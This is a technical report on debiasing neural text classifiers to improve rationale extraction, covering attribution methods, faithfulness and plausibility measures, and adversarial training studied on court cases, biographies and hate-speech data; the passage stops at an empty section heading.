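# Debiasing neural models to improve rationale extraction: methods and evidence

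## Rationales, spurious features and how explanations are scored

A text classifier assigns a label to a document, such as an occupation to a biography, a star rating to a review or an outcome to a court case. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a reader can't tell from the label which words produced it. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) therefore want a rationale along with the label, meaning the words, sentences or paragraphs of the input that count as evidence for the prediction. Some systems generate explanations as new text, but the rationales discussed here are taken directly from the input.

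A classifier can reach high accuracy by relying on a word that correlates with the label in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. Rationales often reveal this reliance by pointing at the word. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training or the model intended to reduce it. Debiased models often give better rationales, as one would expect, but "better" can mean two different things, and a study with good evidence for one may have none for the other.

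### Two ways of getting a rationale

One option is to train an ordinary classifier and explain it afterwards. Post-hoc attribution scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by how much it contributed to the prediction, and the top-scoring tokens become the rationale. Three such methods appear often in work on debiasing.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′ (for text, an all-zero embedding) and adds up the gradients of the output F along the straight line between them:

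IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*) reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one shifts the model's expected output, and averages those shifts over every possible order. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*), starts at the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) applied LRP to text by summing relevance over all the dimensions of each word's embedding.

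The other option is to build the rationale into the model. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the classifier into two networks. The extractor (their "generator") reads the whole input X and outputs a mask M, with a 1 for every token it keeps and a 0 for every token it drops. Multiplying mask and input position by position gives the rationale:

Z = M ⊙ X

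The predictor (their "encoder") then has to produce the label from Z alone. Nobody tells the extractor which words are the right ones. It learns only from the predictor's error and from a penalty on the mask:

Ω(M) = λ₁ Σₜ Mₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁|

The first sum counts the selected tokens, so a larger λ₁ shortens the rationales. Without this term, the extractor could pass on the entire text. The second sum counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, and penalising these switches favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. Because each token is either selected or not, ordinary gradients cannot pass through the selection, so Lei and colleagues sampled masks from the extractor and trained it to make low-loss masks more likely.

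Later models keep this design but vary the details. According to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a widely used version has the length term λ₁ |(Σₜ Mₜ)/l − s|, where l is the length of the text. This term pulls the share of selected tokens towards a preset level s rather than towards zero.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) found training by sampled masks erratic and very sensitive to its settings, so in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* they combined the two options. Their system, FRESH, trains an ordinary classifier and takes post-hoc scores from it, then cuts each text down to the top-scoring tokens and trains a second, independent classifier on them. The scheme can still work when the post-hoc scores are quite unreliable, because the second classifier receives only the selected tokens.

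Select-then-predict models are attractive mainly because the predictor never receives the tokens that the extractor drops. This guarantee covers only the predictor. The extractor still receives the full input, and the rationale does not explain why it selected those tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Attention weights were once considered inherently interpretable too, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

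Nearly all select-then-predict models choose their rationales by the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, write it as

max I(Y; Z) over masks M, subject to Z = M ⊙ X, with M short and mostly contiguous

Here Y is the label and I(Y; Z) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the rationale Z reduces uncertainty about the label. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | Z). The label entropy H(Y) does not depend on the selection, so the extractor in effect minimises H(Y | Z), the uncertainty that remains once the rationale is known. In practice, training minimises the predictor's cross-entropy loss, which approximates H(Y | Z). MMI ranks candidate rationales only by how well they predict the label. Chang and colleagues show with a small probability model that a correlate can predict the label as well as the cause does, so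 MMI cannot distinguish between them.

### Spurious features

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. For example, in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict, from the facts of a case, whether the court had found a human rights violation. In one of their datasets, about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible. The court had rejected these on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without considering the merits, but the dataset labels them "no violation". Almost all of them open with a formulaic sentence that gives the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases that information is in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out. So the word "represented" became a signal for "no violation".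 When the researchers inserted it into the facts of a case that had ended in a violation, the models' prediction flipped.

Biographies are a second case. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 of them from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from everything after the opening sentence. Many of the occupations have a gender imbalance. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) used a subset of five medical occupations, in which women make up 91% of the nurses and men 85% of the surgeons. Words such as "she" and "Mr" are therefore good predictors of a person's occupation, though they have nothing to do with the work.

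Beer reviews are a subtler case because the misleading text is sensible. Reviewers on BeerAdvocate rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste and give an overall score, and a beer that does well on one usually does well on the others. Lei and colleagues measured an average correlation of 63.5% between these ratings, with a maximum of 79.1% between taste and the overall score. A model predicting a high smell score can therefore select the sentence about palate, or the reviewer's closing verdict, as its rationale and lose little or no accuracy. The palate sentence would be the right rationale for the palate score, so whether a feature is spurious depends on the task.

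Lei and colleagues knew about the problem and trained on subsets of reviews in which the ratings diverged. On that data, 96% of the words their extractor picked for appearance fell inside sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model and 38% for a simple linear classifier. The original success of select-then-predict models therefore came from training on debiased data.

These correlations arise in different ways. The closing verdict on a beer depends partly on its smell, so the verdict is an effect of what the model is trying to predict. The state that a human rights complaint targets correlates with certain violations only because some states face certain complaints more often. T.Y.S.S and colleagues deliberately use "deconfounding" for removing all such signals, whether they come from a common cause, reverse causation or some other accident of the data. This report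 uses "debiasing" just as broadly.

It also covers demographic bias, though this is morally very different from a stock sentence in a court file. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that if a classifier recognises the under-represented gender in an occupation less often than the other, that gender's share of the people it correctly identifies is even lower than its share of the occupation. A recruiter who relied on such a classifier would make an existing imbalance worse.

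For rationale extraction, however, gender words and stock sentences pose the same problem. The way the data was produced makes a feature predictive, the model learns to use it, and the rationale includes it. Similar remedies also apply, since one can delete a pronoun or a paragraph number and rebalance the data by gender or any other recorded attribute. Some features belong to both groups. T.Y.S.S and colleagues treat the respondent state both as a quirk of which cases reach the court and as nationality information on which no judge may base a decision.

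### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers often conflate. A rationale is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It is plausible if people find it convincing, which in practice means it agrees with the evidence human annotators marked.

A rationale can easily be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, since a sensible-looking highlight would signal a correct answer. Yet the highlights would not show how the classifier reached its answers. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending,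 finds the stated grounds reasonable, and takes them for the real ones.

Nobody can measure faithfulness by asking people, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject using correct labels to measure faithfulness, since a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model, so anyone who looks hard enough will find an input on which it fails.

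When a classifier relies on spurious features, a faithful rationale can be implausible. If a classifier uses "she" to recognise nurses, then the faithful rationale is "she", and an annotator will reject it. Chang and colleagues concede that when MMI picks the wrong sentence of a beer review, the rationale may still accurately describe the model's behaviour. An implausible rationale can therefore result from a flaw in the classifier rather than in the explanation method.

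### The measures

Many later papers take their measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. Its two measures of faithfulness work by deleting text. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full input x, and let r be the rationale. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

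Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the rationale is deleted. The drop should be large if the rationale mattered, so a high score is good. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the rationale is kept. This should be small if the rationale is enough by itself, so a low score is good, despite the name. Both scores can be negative. When a method gives tokens graded scores instead of selecting a fixed set, DeYoung and colleagues delete (or keep) the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results, which they call the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

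Neither number measures faithfulness cleanly. A text with words removed looks unlike the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a model's score may drop for that reason alone. The scores also depend on which model supplies the probability p. Brandl and colleagues computed sufficiency for all their models with one separate, larger classifier, to put them on an equal footing. This measures how informative the selected words are to that classifier, rather than whether the model being explained used them. DeYoung and colleagues report no faithfulness scores for select-then-predict models because they regard these models as faithful by construction, so any improvement they report for one is an improvement in plausibility.

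The measures of plausibility compare r with h, the set of tokens that annotators marked:

precision = |r ∩ h| / |r|

recall = |r ∩ h| / |h|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the rationale that the annotators also marked, recall is the share of their marks that the rationale found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. When scores are graded, evaluators must first decide how many tokens to take. They commonly take as many as the annotators marked in that document. T.Y.S.S and colleagues do this with paragraphs and call the result precision@Oracle, while Brandl and colleagues do it with tokens and call it recall at k (R@k). Precision and recall are equal when the rationale and the annotation are the same size, so precision@Oracle and R@k are the same measure applied to different units.

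Another solution is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which avoids choosing a single threshold for the token scores. It summarises precision and recall across all thresholds in one figure. A method scores higher when it ranks the marked tokens above the rest.

These scores need reference points. On one of the court datasets, ordering the paragraphs at random already gives a precision@Oracle of 36.65%, so 40% is a poor score. Agreement between annotators gives an upper reference point, and it is imperfect. In *ERASER*, annotators' token F1 against one another or against the majority ranges from 0.617 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.871 on fact-checking. Annotators also tend to stop once they have marked enough evidence to settle the label, so a token that is valid evidence can count as an error.

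Results from the same benchmark show that the two kinds of measure can rank explanations of the same model differently. DeYoung and colleagues explained a single movie-review classifier in several ways, including with its attention weights and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. The attention weights agreed much more closely with annotators (AUPRC of 0.417, against 0.280 for LIME), but LIME was better at finding the words the classifier needed (comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.129 for attention).

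### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a linear classifier decides whether a biography describes a nurse. It adds up the contributions of the features present, and a positive total means "nurse". One biography contains the spurious word "she" and the relevant phrase "patient support", which an annotator has marked. Before debiasing, "she" contributes 3 and "patient support" contributes 1. Debiasing reduces the contribution of "she" to 0.3 and leaves the other unchanged. The rationale is the feature that contributes more, so it changes from "she" to "patient support".

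In a linear model, attributions can be computed exactly. With a baseline of zero and no constant term, Integrated Gradients and LRP both return each feature's weight times its value, here 3 for "she" and 1 for the phrase. SHAP measures each feature against its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), so if half of all biographies contain "she", the word scores 1.5 instead. If the phrase is rare, it still scores close to 1 and the ranking stays the same. The logistic function converts the totals into the following probabilities.

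| | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of "she" | 3 | 0.3 |
| Contribution of "patient support" | 1 | 1 |
| Top-ranked rationale | "she" | "patient support" |
| Share of the total from the rationale | 75% | 77% |
| Precision and recall | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of "nurse" | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.05 |

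The top-ranked rationale was faithful both before and after debiasing, since it named the feature that contributed most, but its plausibility rose from zero to perfect agreement. The explanation method was exact in both cases, so the improvement came from the change in the classifier. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency got slightly worse because the debiased classifier has less confidence to lose. A reader who looked only at those two rows would wrongly conclude that debiasing had harmed the explanations.

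Debiasing can fail in two ways, the first of which is that the model starts relying on another spurious word. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from their biographies. Their classifiers still identified men's and women's occupations correctly at different rates, and the gaps still followed the gender balance of each occupation, because other words acted as proxies for gender. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. In the illustration, the 2.7 points that "she" lost might move to the name of a women's college. The rationale would then be as faithful and as implausible as before, but a researcher who checked only that "she" had gone would count the debiasing as a success. T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their court models, which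 still agreed poorly with the legal expert after debiasing.

The second failure is that the attribution method misses a word the classifier uses. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x, the only input, goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the plain gradient at x = 2 is zero. A method that relies on it gives x no credit, while Integrated Gradients gives x the full 1. If debiasing left a classifier in such a flat region with respect to "she", the classifier would still depend on the word, but a gradient-based rationale would omit it and show "patient support". Agreement with the annotator would then rise while faithfulness fell.

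When a study reports that debiasing brought rationales closer to human judgement, the model may have stopped using the spurious feature, or the explanation may only have stopped showing it. The two cases look the same from the rationales alone. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that reliably separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method.

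## Adversarial training that hides a spurious attribute from the model

Deleting a spurious word from the input leaves other words that reveal the same attribute, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found when they removed pronouns from biographies. Adversarial training instead targets the attribute itself by changing the encoder, the part of a classifier that turns a text into a vector of numbers. A second classifier learns to predict the attribute, such as a person's gender, from that vector, and training changes the encoder to make this prediction harder. If the vector carried no information about gender, the occupation classifier, which receives only the vector, could not use gender. A faithful rationale would then no longer include "she", "Mrs" or the name of a women's college.

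### Gradient reversal, step by step

The usual technique is gradient reversal. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* to train one classifier that would work on both labelled images of one kind, such as computer-generated pictures, and unlabelled images of another, such as photographs. They trained the classifier's encoder to produce vectors from which a second classifier could not distinguish the two kinds. The same training can be applied to any attribute recorded for each training document.

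The network has an encoder F, a task classifier C and one discriminator Dₖ for each attribute k that it should hide. The encoder turns the text x into the vector F(x). From that vector, C predicts the label y and each Dₖ predicts the value aₖ of its attribute. The joint loss that T.Y.S.S and colleagues use for several attributes at once is

E = L(C(F(x)), y) − Σₖ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), aₖ)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, and the weight λₖ sets how much hiding attribute k matters relative to predicting the label. Training adjusts the encoder and the task classifier to lower E, and the discriminators to raise it. Because a discriminator's loss has a minus sign in E, the discriminator raises E by lowering its loss.

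With a single attribute and a step size μ, the weights θ of the three parts change like this at each step:

Discriminator: θ_D ← θ_D − μ ∂L_D/∂θ_D

Task classifier: θ_C ← θ_C − μ ∂L_C/∂θ_C

Encoder: θ_F ← θ_F − μ (∂L_C/∂θ_F − λ ∂L_D/∂θ_F)

The discriminator learns to predict the attribute, and the task classifier learns to predict the label. The encoder learns to lower the task loss and raise the discriminator loss. If the sign in front of λ were a plus, the encoder would learn to lower both losses, and its vectors would reveal the attribute more clearly than before.

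A layer between the encoder and the discriminator passes the encoder's vector on unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. No real function has both properties, so *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) treats the layer as a "pseudo-function". Ordinary training software can still run it, and all parts of the network train at the same time.

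Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of λ. Suppose one weight in the encoder controls how strongly the word "represented" shows up in the vector for a court case. The task gradient would raise this weight by 0.2, because the word helps to predict "no violation". The discriminator's gradient would raise it by 0.5, because the discriminator has to detect this word. With λ = 0.2, the weight changes by 0.2 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.1, so the word still becomes more prominent. With λ = 1, it changes by 0.2 − (1 × 0.5) = −0.3, so the word becomes less prominent.

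The adversarial loss penalises information about the spurious attribute, and the task loss alone determines what the model uses instead. Because the adversarial loss does not measure rationales, any improvement in them is a side effect.

### What the method needs and what it cannot guarantee

Adversarial training requires someone to name the attribute in advance and label every training document with its value. In human rights cases, the accused state is easy to label because it is in the court's records, but nobody can label a stock phrase they haven't noticed. If particular words cause the problem, one can also directly limit the bias of single tokens in the rationale, which a later section covers.

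The discriminator's failure is also weak evidence that the encoder has removed the attribute. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, using race labels inferred from location and wording. By the end of training, the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on their balanced data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the discriminator, on its vectors. This classifier identified race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

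The adversary had reduced the leak, since the fresh classifier's accuracy without it was 64.5%. But strengthening the adversary did not reliably help. Raising λ to 3 increased the classifier's accuracy to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the sentiment predictions fell to chance. Using five discriminators at once lowered the classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the sentiment task. Elazar and Goldberg also found that rare words were more common in the tweets from which the author's race could still be predicted, probably because rare words get few updates. Rare spurious words may therefore be the most likely to remain in a rationale.

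Adversarial training has a more serious problem when the attribute correlates with the label. In a dataset with equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, where women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons, a discriminator can predict gender with 80% accuracy from a vector that encodes only the occupation. Pushing that accuracy down to 50% would mean destroying information about the occupation.

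Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, observed this plateau in their experiments and showed why it does not guarantee that the encoder is clean. They prove, for a simplified linear model, that an encoder that still depends on the spurious attribute can give the discriminator exactly the same accuracy as the clean encoder. This encoder also separates the task's classes by a wider margin, so training can lead to it instead of the clean one.

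To measure reliance on the attribute, they compared a classifier's accuracy with that of a clean one on the minority examples, where the usual correlation fails:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy on minority examples / clean classifier's accuracy on them|

One of Kumar, Tan and Sharma's tasks was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, where words such as "no" and "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Adversarial training lowered the score on this task but left it well above zero. It did not significantly lower the score on two Twitter tasks. When they started from a classifier that did not use the negation words, adversarial training made it start using them. This worries me more than the incomplete removal, because a debiasing method should at least not bias an unbiased model.

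Later designs hide the attribute better. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) passes the encoder's output through a further module. That module's output leaked less demographic information than the alternatives on every dataset tested, but on Twitter data the encoder's own output still contained a good deal of it.

### Court cases and a legal expert

Even partial removal of the attribute could shift the model's attention to better evidence, so rationales might still improve in practice. T.Y.S.S and colleagues tested this on the European Court of Human Rights cases. In Task J, the model predicted whether the court had found any violation. The other tasks used a second dataset of about 11,000 cases, all admissible, which covers ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. In Task B, the model predicted which articles the applicant accused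 the state of violating, and in Task A, it predicted which ones the court found violated. In a variant called A given B, the model also received the list of alleged articles, as the court does, and predicted which allegations succeeded.

The researchers did not know all the spurious features beforehand, so they searched for them with decision trees, much simpler models that classify a case by whether certain words occur in it. They trained trees only three levels deep, removed the words the trees had used, trained new trees on the remaining words, and repeated this. To exclude very rare words, they scored each word t against each label y by local mutual information, p(t, y) × log(p(t | y) / p(t)), which is high only for words that are both frequent and closely tied to the label. One of the researchers, a specialist in the court's law, then sorted the collected words into relevant and spurious,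 which takes far less of an expert's time than marking up whole cases.

For Task J the spurious words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". "Represented" occurs in 68% of the non-violation cases and 17% of the violation cases. The lists for the other tasks are more debatable. The expert counted a word as relevant if it could enter legal reasoning by itself, and so rejected "religious", because the legally important word in "religious freedom" is "freedom". The spurious lists also include "detained" and "investigation", which another lawyer might well have counted as relevant. T.Y.S.S and colleagues accept that experts could disagree about which words are spurious.

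The researchers took two more attributes from the case records, the respondent state and the length of the text. In Task J, violation cases average 55 sentences and the others 35. Paragraph numbers also correlated with the outcome. In an admissible case the numbering begins in an earlier section, so the facts start at paragraph 6 on average, compared with paragraph 2 for the non-violation class. The researchers deleted these numbers. An ordinary model relied on them so heavily that its macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) fell from 81.23 to 51.16 when they were removed from the test cases.

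They used gradient reversal for everything else, with one discriminator for the state, one for the length and one for the presence of each spurious word. They then scored every token with Integrated Gradients, combined the token scores into paragraph scores adjusted for paragraph length, and checked how many of the top-scoring paragraphs an expert had marked. The table gives precision@Oracle in per cent.

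| | J, validation | J, test | B | A | A given B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 38.67 | 28.22 | 36.65 | 36.65 | 36.65 |
| Ordinary training | 39.04 | 29.73 | 39.07 | 40.10 | 41.36 |
| Paragraph numbers deleted | 41.81 | 31.53 | 41.47 | 41.93 | 41.86 |
| Numbers deleted, state hidden | 42.29 | 33.37 | 42.36 | 43.56 | 43.16 |
| Numbers deleted, length hidden | 42.21 | 33.58 | 43.55 | 43.12 | 43.75 |
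| Numbers deleted, words hidden | 42.96 | 33.77 | 43.34 | 44.48 | 44.39 |
| Numbers deleted, all three hidden | 44.42 | 34.48 | 44.84 | 45.95 | 44.91 |
| p-value, last model against numbers deleted | 0.164 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.071 |

The ordinary model chose paragraphs only slightly better than a random ordering, by 1.5 points on the Task J test set and 3.5 points on Task A. Full debiasing raised those margins to 6.3 and 9.3 points. That is a large relative gain from a very low start, and more than half of the top-ranked paragraphs were still ones the expert had not marked.

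Every model with a hidden attribute beat the one with only the paragraph numbers deleted, and hiding all three attributes worked best on every task, but the statistical support for this pattern is limited. Task J has 25 annotated cases in each of its two columns, and the other three tasks share a single set of 50, so the columns are not independent. The standard errors are around three points. The p-values test only the adversaries' effect beyond that of deleting paragraph numbers. With five tests, a strict correction would require p < 0.01, which only Task A meets.

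Debiasing improved the rationales with little loss of accuracy. Between ordinary training and full debiasing, macro-F1 rose from 81.23 to 81.53 on Task J and from 68.23 to 69.26 on A given B, but fell from 68.42 to 66.75 on Task B and from 58.80 to 58.06 on Task A. The loss would probably have been larger if the model had been relying entirely on the hidden attributes, or if adversarial training had removed much of the legal content.

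The expert also rated highlighted versions of 40 cases from −2 to 2, in no fixed order, so that position did not reveal which model had produced each one. The average rating for whether the highlights were enough to support the prediction rose from 0.150 with only the paragraph numbers deleted to 0.550 with full debiasing. The average for freedom from irrelevant words rose from 0.475 to 0.625. The debiased model tended to highlight continuous passages, while the other highlighted scattered single words. But the same expert had also chosen which words to hide and marked the evidence for Task J, so they were likely to prefer a model trained to ignore the words they had rejected. The results on Tasks A and B are better evidence because an earlier team had collected those annotations, although it collected them for Task B, not Task A.

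The word search had evident gaps, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement. On Task B the trees lost little accuracy even after several rounds of deletion, because other topical words could replace the deleted ones, and a neural network can presumably make the same substitutions. Sentence openings also still received high scores after debiasing, perhaps as a leftover from counting sentences. Some of the disagreement may also reflect differences among lawyers, but T.Y.S.S and colleagues had no measure of how far experts agree with one another. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) set out to measure this by having two experts in human rights law mark the evidence in 40 cases from the same court.

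The difficulty persists with newer models. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), two legal experts, working under separate guidelines, assessed rationales extracted for the court's cases and disagreed with the extraction techniques. Not every kind of debiasing helps here. Brandl and colleagues narrowed the performance gaps between groups on this court's cases without improving the explanations, as the next section describes.

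### Hate speech and the gap between groups

The court study combined adversaries only with one another. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, compared an adversary with the more obvious remedy of showing the model which words people consider evidence. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Annotators had labelled each post as normal, offensive or hateful, marked the words that justified the label, and named the group the post was about.

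Their system, Fair-REF, adds two parts to RoBERTa, a widely used language encoder. A discriminator predicts the targeted group behind a gradient reversal layer, and a rationale head predicts for each token whether annotators marked it. The encoder's weights change to lower

L_task + λ_rat L_rat − λ_adv L_adv

where L_rat is the rationale head's error, L_adv is the discriminator's error, λ_rat is 0.2 and λ_adv is normally 0.5. The scores below do not come from the rationale head. They come from Integrated Gradients and SHAP applied to the label prediction, so the model does not get credit merely for reproducing the annotations it was trained on.

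The main concern of Talukdar and colleagues is whether explanations are equally good for posts about different groups. They take the average agreement with annotators μ_g (measured by AUPRC) for each of eight groups and define the explanation fairness gap as the largest difference between any two:

EFG = max over g, g′ of |μ_g − μ_g′|

It is zero when the explanations match human judgement to the same degree for all groups, even if that degree is low. To separate the effects of the two added parts, the researchers trained the model with neither part, with each part alone, and with both.

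| Training | Macro-F1 | Agreement, Integrated Gradients | Agreement, SHAP | Gap, Integrated Gradients | Gap, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.7240 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| Task and rationales | 0.7320 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| Task and adversary | 0.7350 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.7394 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Under Integrated Gradients, the adversary alone raised agreement with human rationales from 0.55 to 0.56, while rationale supervision alone raised it to 0.58. The adversary mainly affected the gap, which it cut from 0.058 to 0.036. This fits the mechanism, because hiding the targeted group removes a reason for the model to treat posts about different groups differently but gives it no information about which words count as evidence. Under SHAP, agreement differed less, at 0.49 with the adversary and 0.50 with rationale supervision.

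Hiding the group also doesn't suit this task well. A post often counts as hate speech because of whom it attacks, and the words an annotator marks may include the slur that names the group. Unlike the word "represented" in a court file, the attribute is therefore partly spurious and partly evidence. This may be one reason the adversary improved agreement so little. The gap between groups narrowed without making explanations worse for the groups that had the best ones. Between plain RoBERTa and the full system, agreement under Integrated Gradients rose from 0.61 to 0.63 for posts about women and from 0.56 to 0.60 for posts about refugees.

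The researchers also varied λ_adv while keeping the rationale supervision fixed. They report these runs twice, with the same explanation scores but different classification scores.

| λ_adv | Agreement, Integrated Gradients | Gap, Integrated Gradients | Macro-F1, main text | Macro-F1, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.55 | 0.061 | not given | 0.7537 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.048 | 0.7371 | 0.7448 |
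| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.037 | 0.7383 | 0.7252 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.7394 | 0.7340 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.024 | 0.7332 | 0.7327 |

Each increase in the adversary's strength narrowed the gap. The reported results conflict on whether this reduced accuracy. Macro-F1 is highest at a strength of 0.5 in the main text, but at zero in the appendix.

The first row is a bigger problem. Its model, which has rationale supervision and no adversary, is the same as "task and rationales" in the earlier table, and the paper treats the two as equivalent. Yet its agreement score is 0.58 in that table and 0.55 here. If 0.55 is right, rationale supervision did nothing and the adversary produced the whole gain, which reverses the finding of the component comparison.

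Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. Plain RoBERTa has an accuracy of 0.6924 in the table of classification results, 0.7480 in the component comparison and 0.84 alongside the explanation scores. Its agreement under Integrated Gradients is 0.56 in one place and 0.55 in another, a difference as large as the adversary's entire effect on that measure. For BERT, an older encoder, the best and worst groups score 0.58 and 0.47, a gap of 0.11, but the paper lists it as 0.08. All the models used a single random seed. I would trust the narrowing of the gap more than any difference of 0.01 to 0.03 in agreement, because the narrowing appears under both attribution methods and throughout the sweep.

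Talukdar and colleagues measured only plausibility. They did not delete the highlighted words to see whether the prediction changed, and they caution that closer agreement with annotators does not make an explanation faithful.

### Explanations before and after, without human rationales

Two other studies compared what a model's explanations highlighted before and after adversarial training. Neither had human rationales to score the explanations against, but the location of the spurious feature was known in both.

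Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, studied smile detection in photographs of faces, which they selected so that neckties and smiles appeared together more often than they naturally do. They used layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients to measure how much of the explanation fell inside a rectangle around the tie. Moving the classifier's decision threshold left the saliency maps unchanged because the network stays the same. Two forms of adversarial fine-tuning reduced the relevance of the tie region, although the averaged maps kept most of their original pattern. Methods that directly edit the network's internal representation of the tie changed the maps more visibly but reduced accuracy somewhat.

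The other study shows how much the verdict can depend on the choice of explanation method. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to identify a writer's native language from English text. The classifiers were meant to use style, such as a misplaced "the", but an ordinary one trained on Reddit posts relied on topic and labeled writers who mentioned Finland as native Finnish speakers.

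The researchers scored each word by how over-represented it was in each language's posts, rather than listing the spurious topics by hand. The highest-scoring words were nearly all names of places and politicians. The researchers then turned the scores into a topic distribution for the discriminator to predict. This method doesn't require naming the attribute in advance, but it assumes that the words most closely tied to a label are spurious. In sentiment classification those words would include "excellent" and "awful", and hiding them would remove the right rationale.

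Plain gradient reversal reached only 12.7% accuracy on a set of student essays by writers with eleven native languages, against 62.0% for ordinary training. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues think that gradient reversal works for simple categories but not for a distribution of topics. They instead alternated between training the discriminator and the encoder, and rewarded the encoder when the discriminator's output was spread evenly over all topics. But a retrained discriminator could still recover the topics each time, because the encoder had only stored them in a different form. So they kept every earlier discriminator and trained the encoder against one drawn at random from the growing pool. Accuracy on the essays returned to 61.9%, and accuracy on essays about an unfamiliar topic rose from 58.3% to 60.4%.

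In the Reddit posts, the words with the highest average attention weights before debiasing were all geographical terms, such as "sweden", "france" and "greece". Afterwards they were all function words, such as "the", "in", "to" and "of", as a linguist would hope. A second list used the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each word. It too had consisted entirely of geographical terms before debiasing, and 6 of its 18 entries still were afterwards ("greece", "romania", "france", "finland", "french" and "finnish"). Attention weights alone would not have shown that these terms still affected the model's predictions.

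A test of the model's behaviour supports the less favourable list. When the researchers masked the 20 most topical words for each language in the test posts, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 32.8%, and the debiased one's fell from 48.8% to 38.7%. Adversarial training had roughly halved the dependence on those words, although the attention weights had suggested that it removed the dependence completely.

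## Balancing the data and down-weighting easy examples

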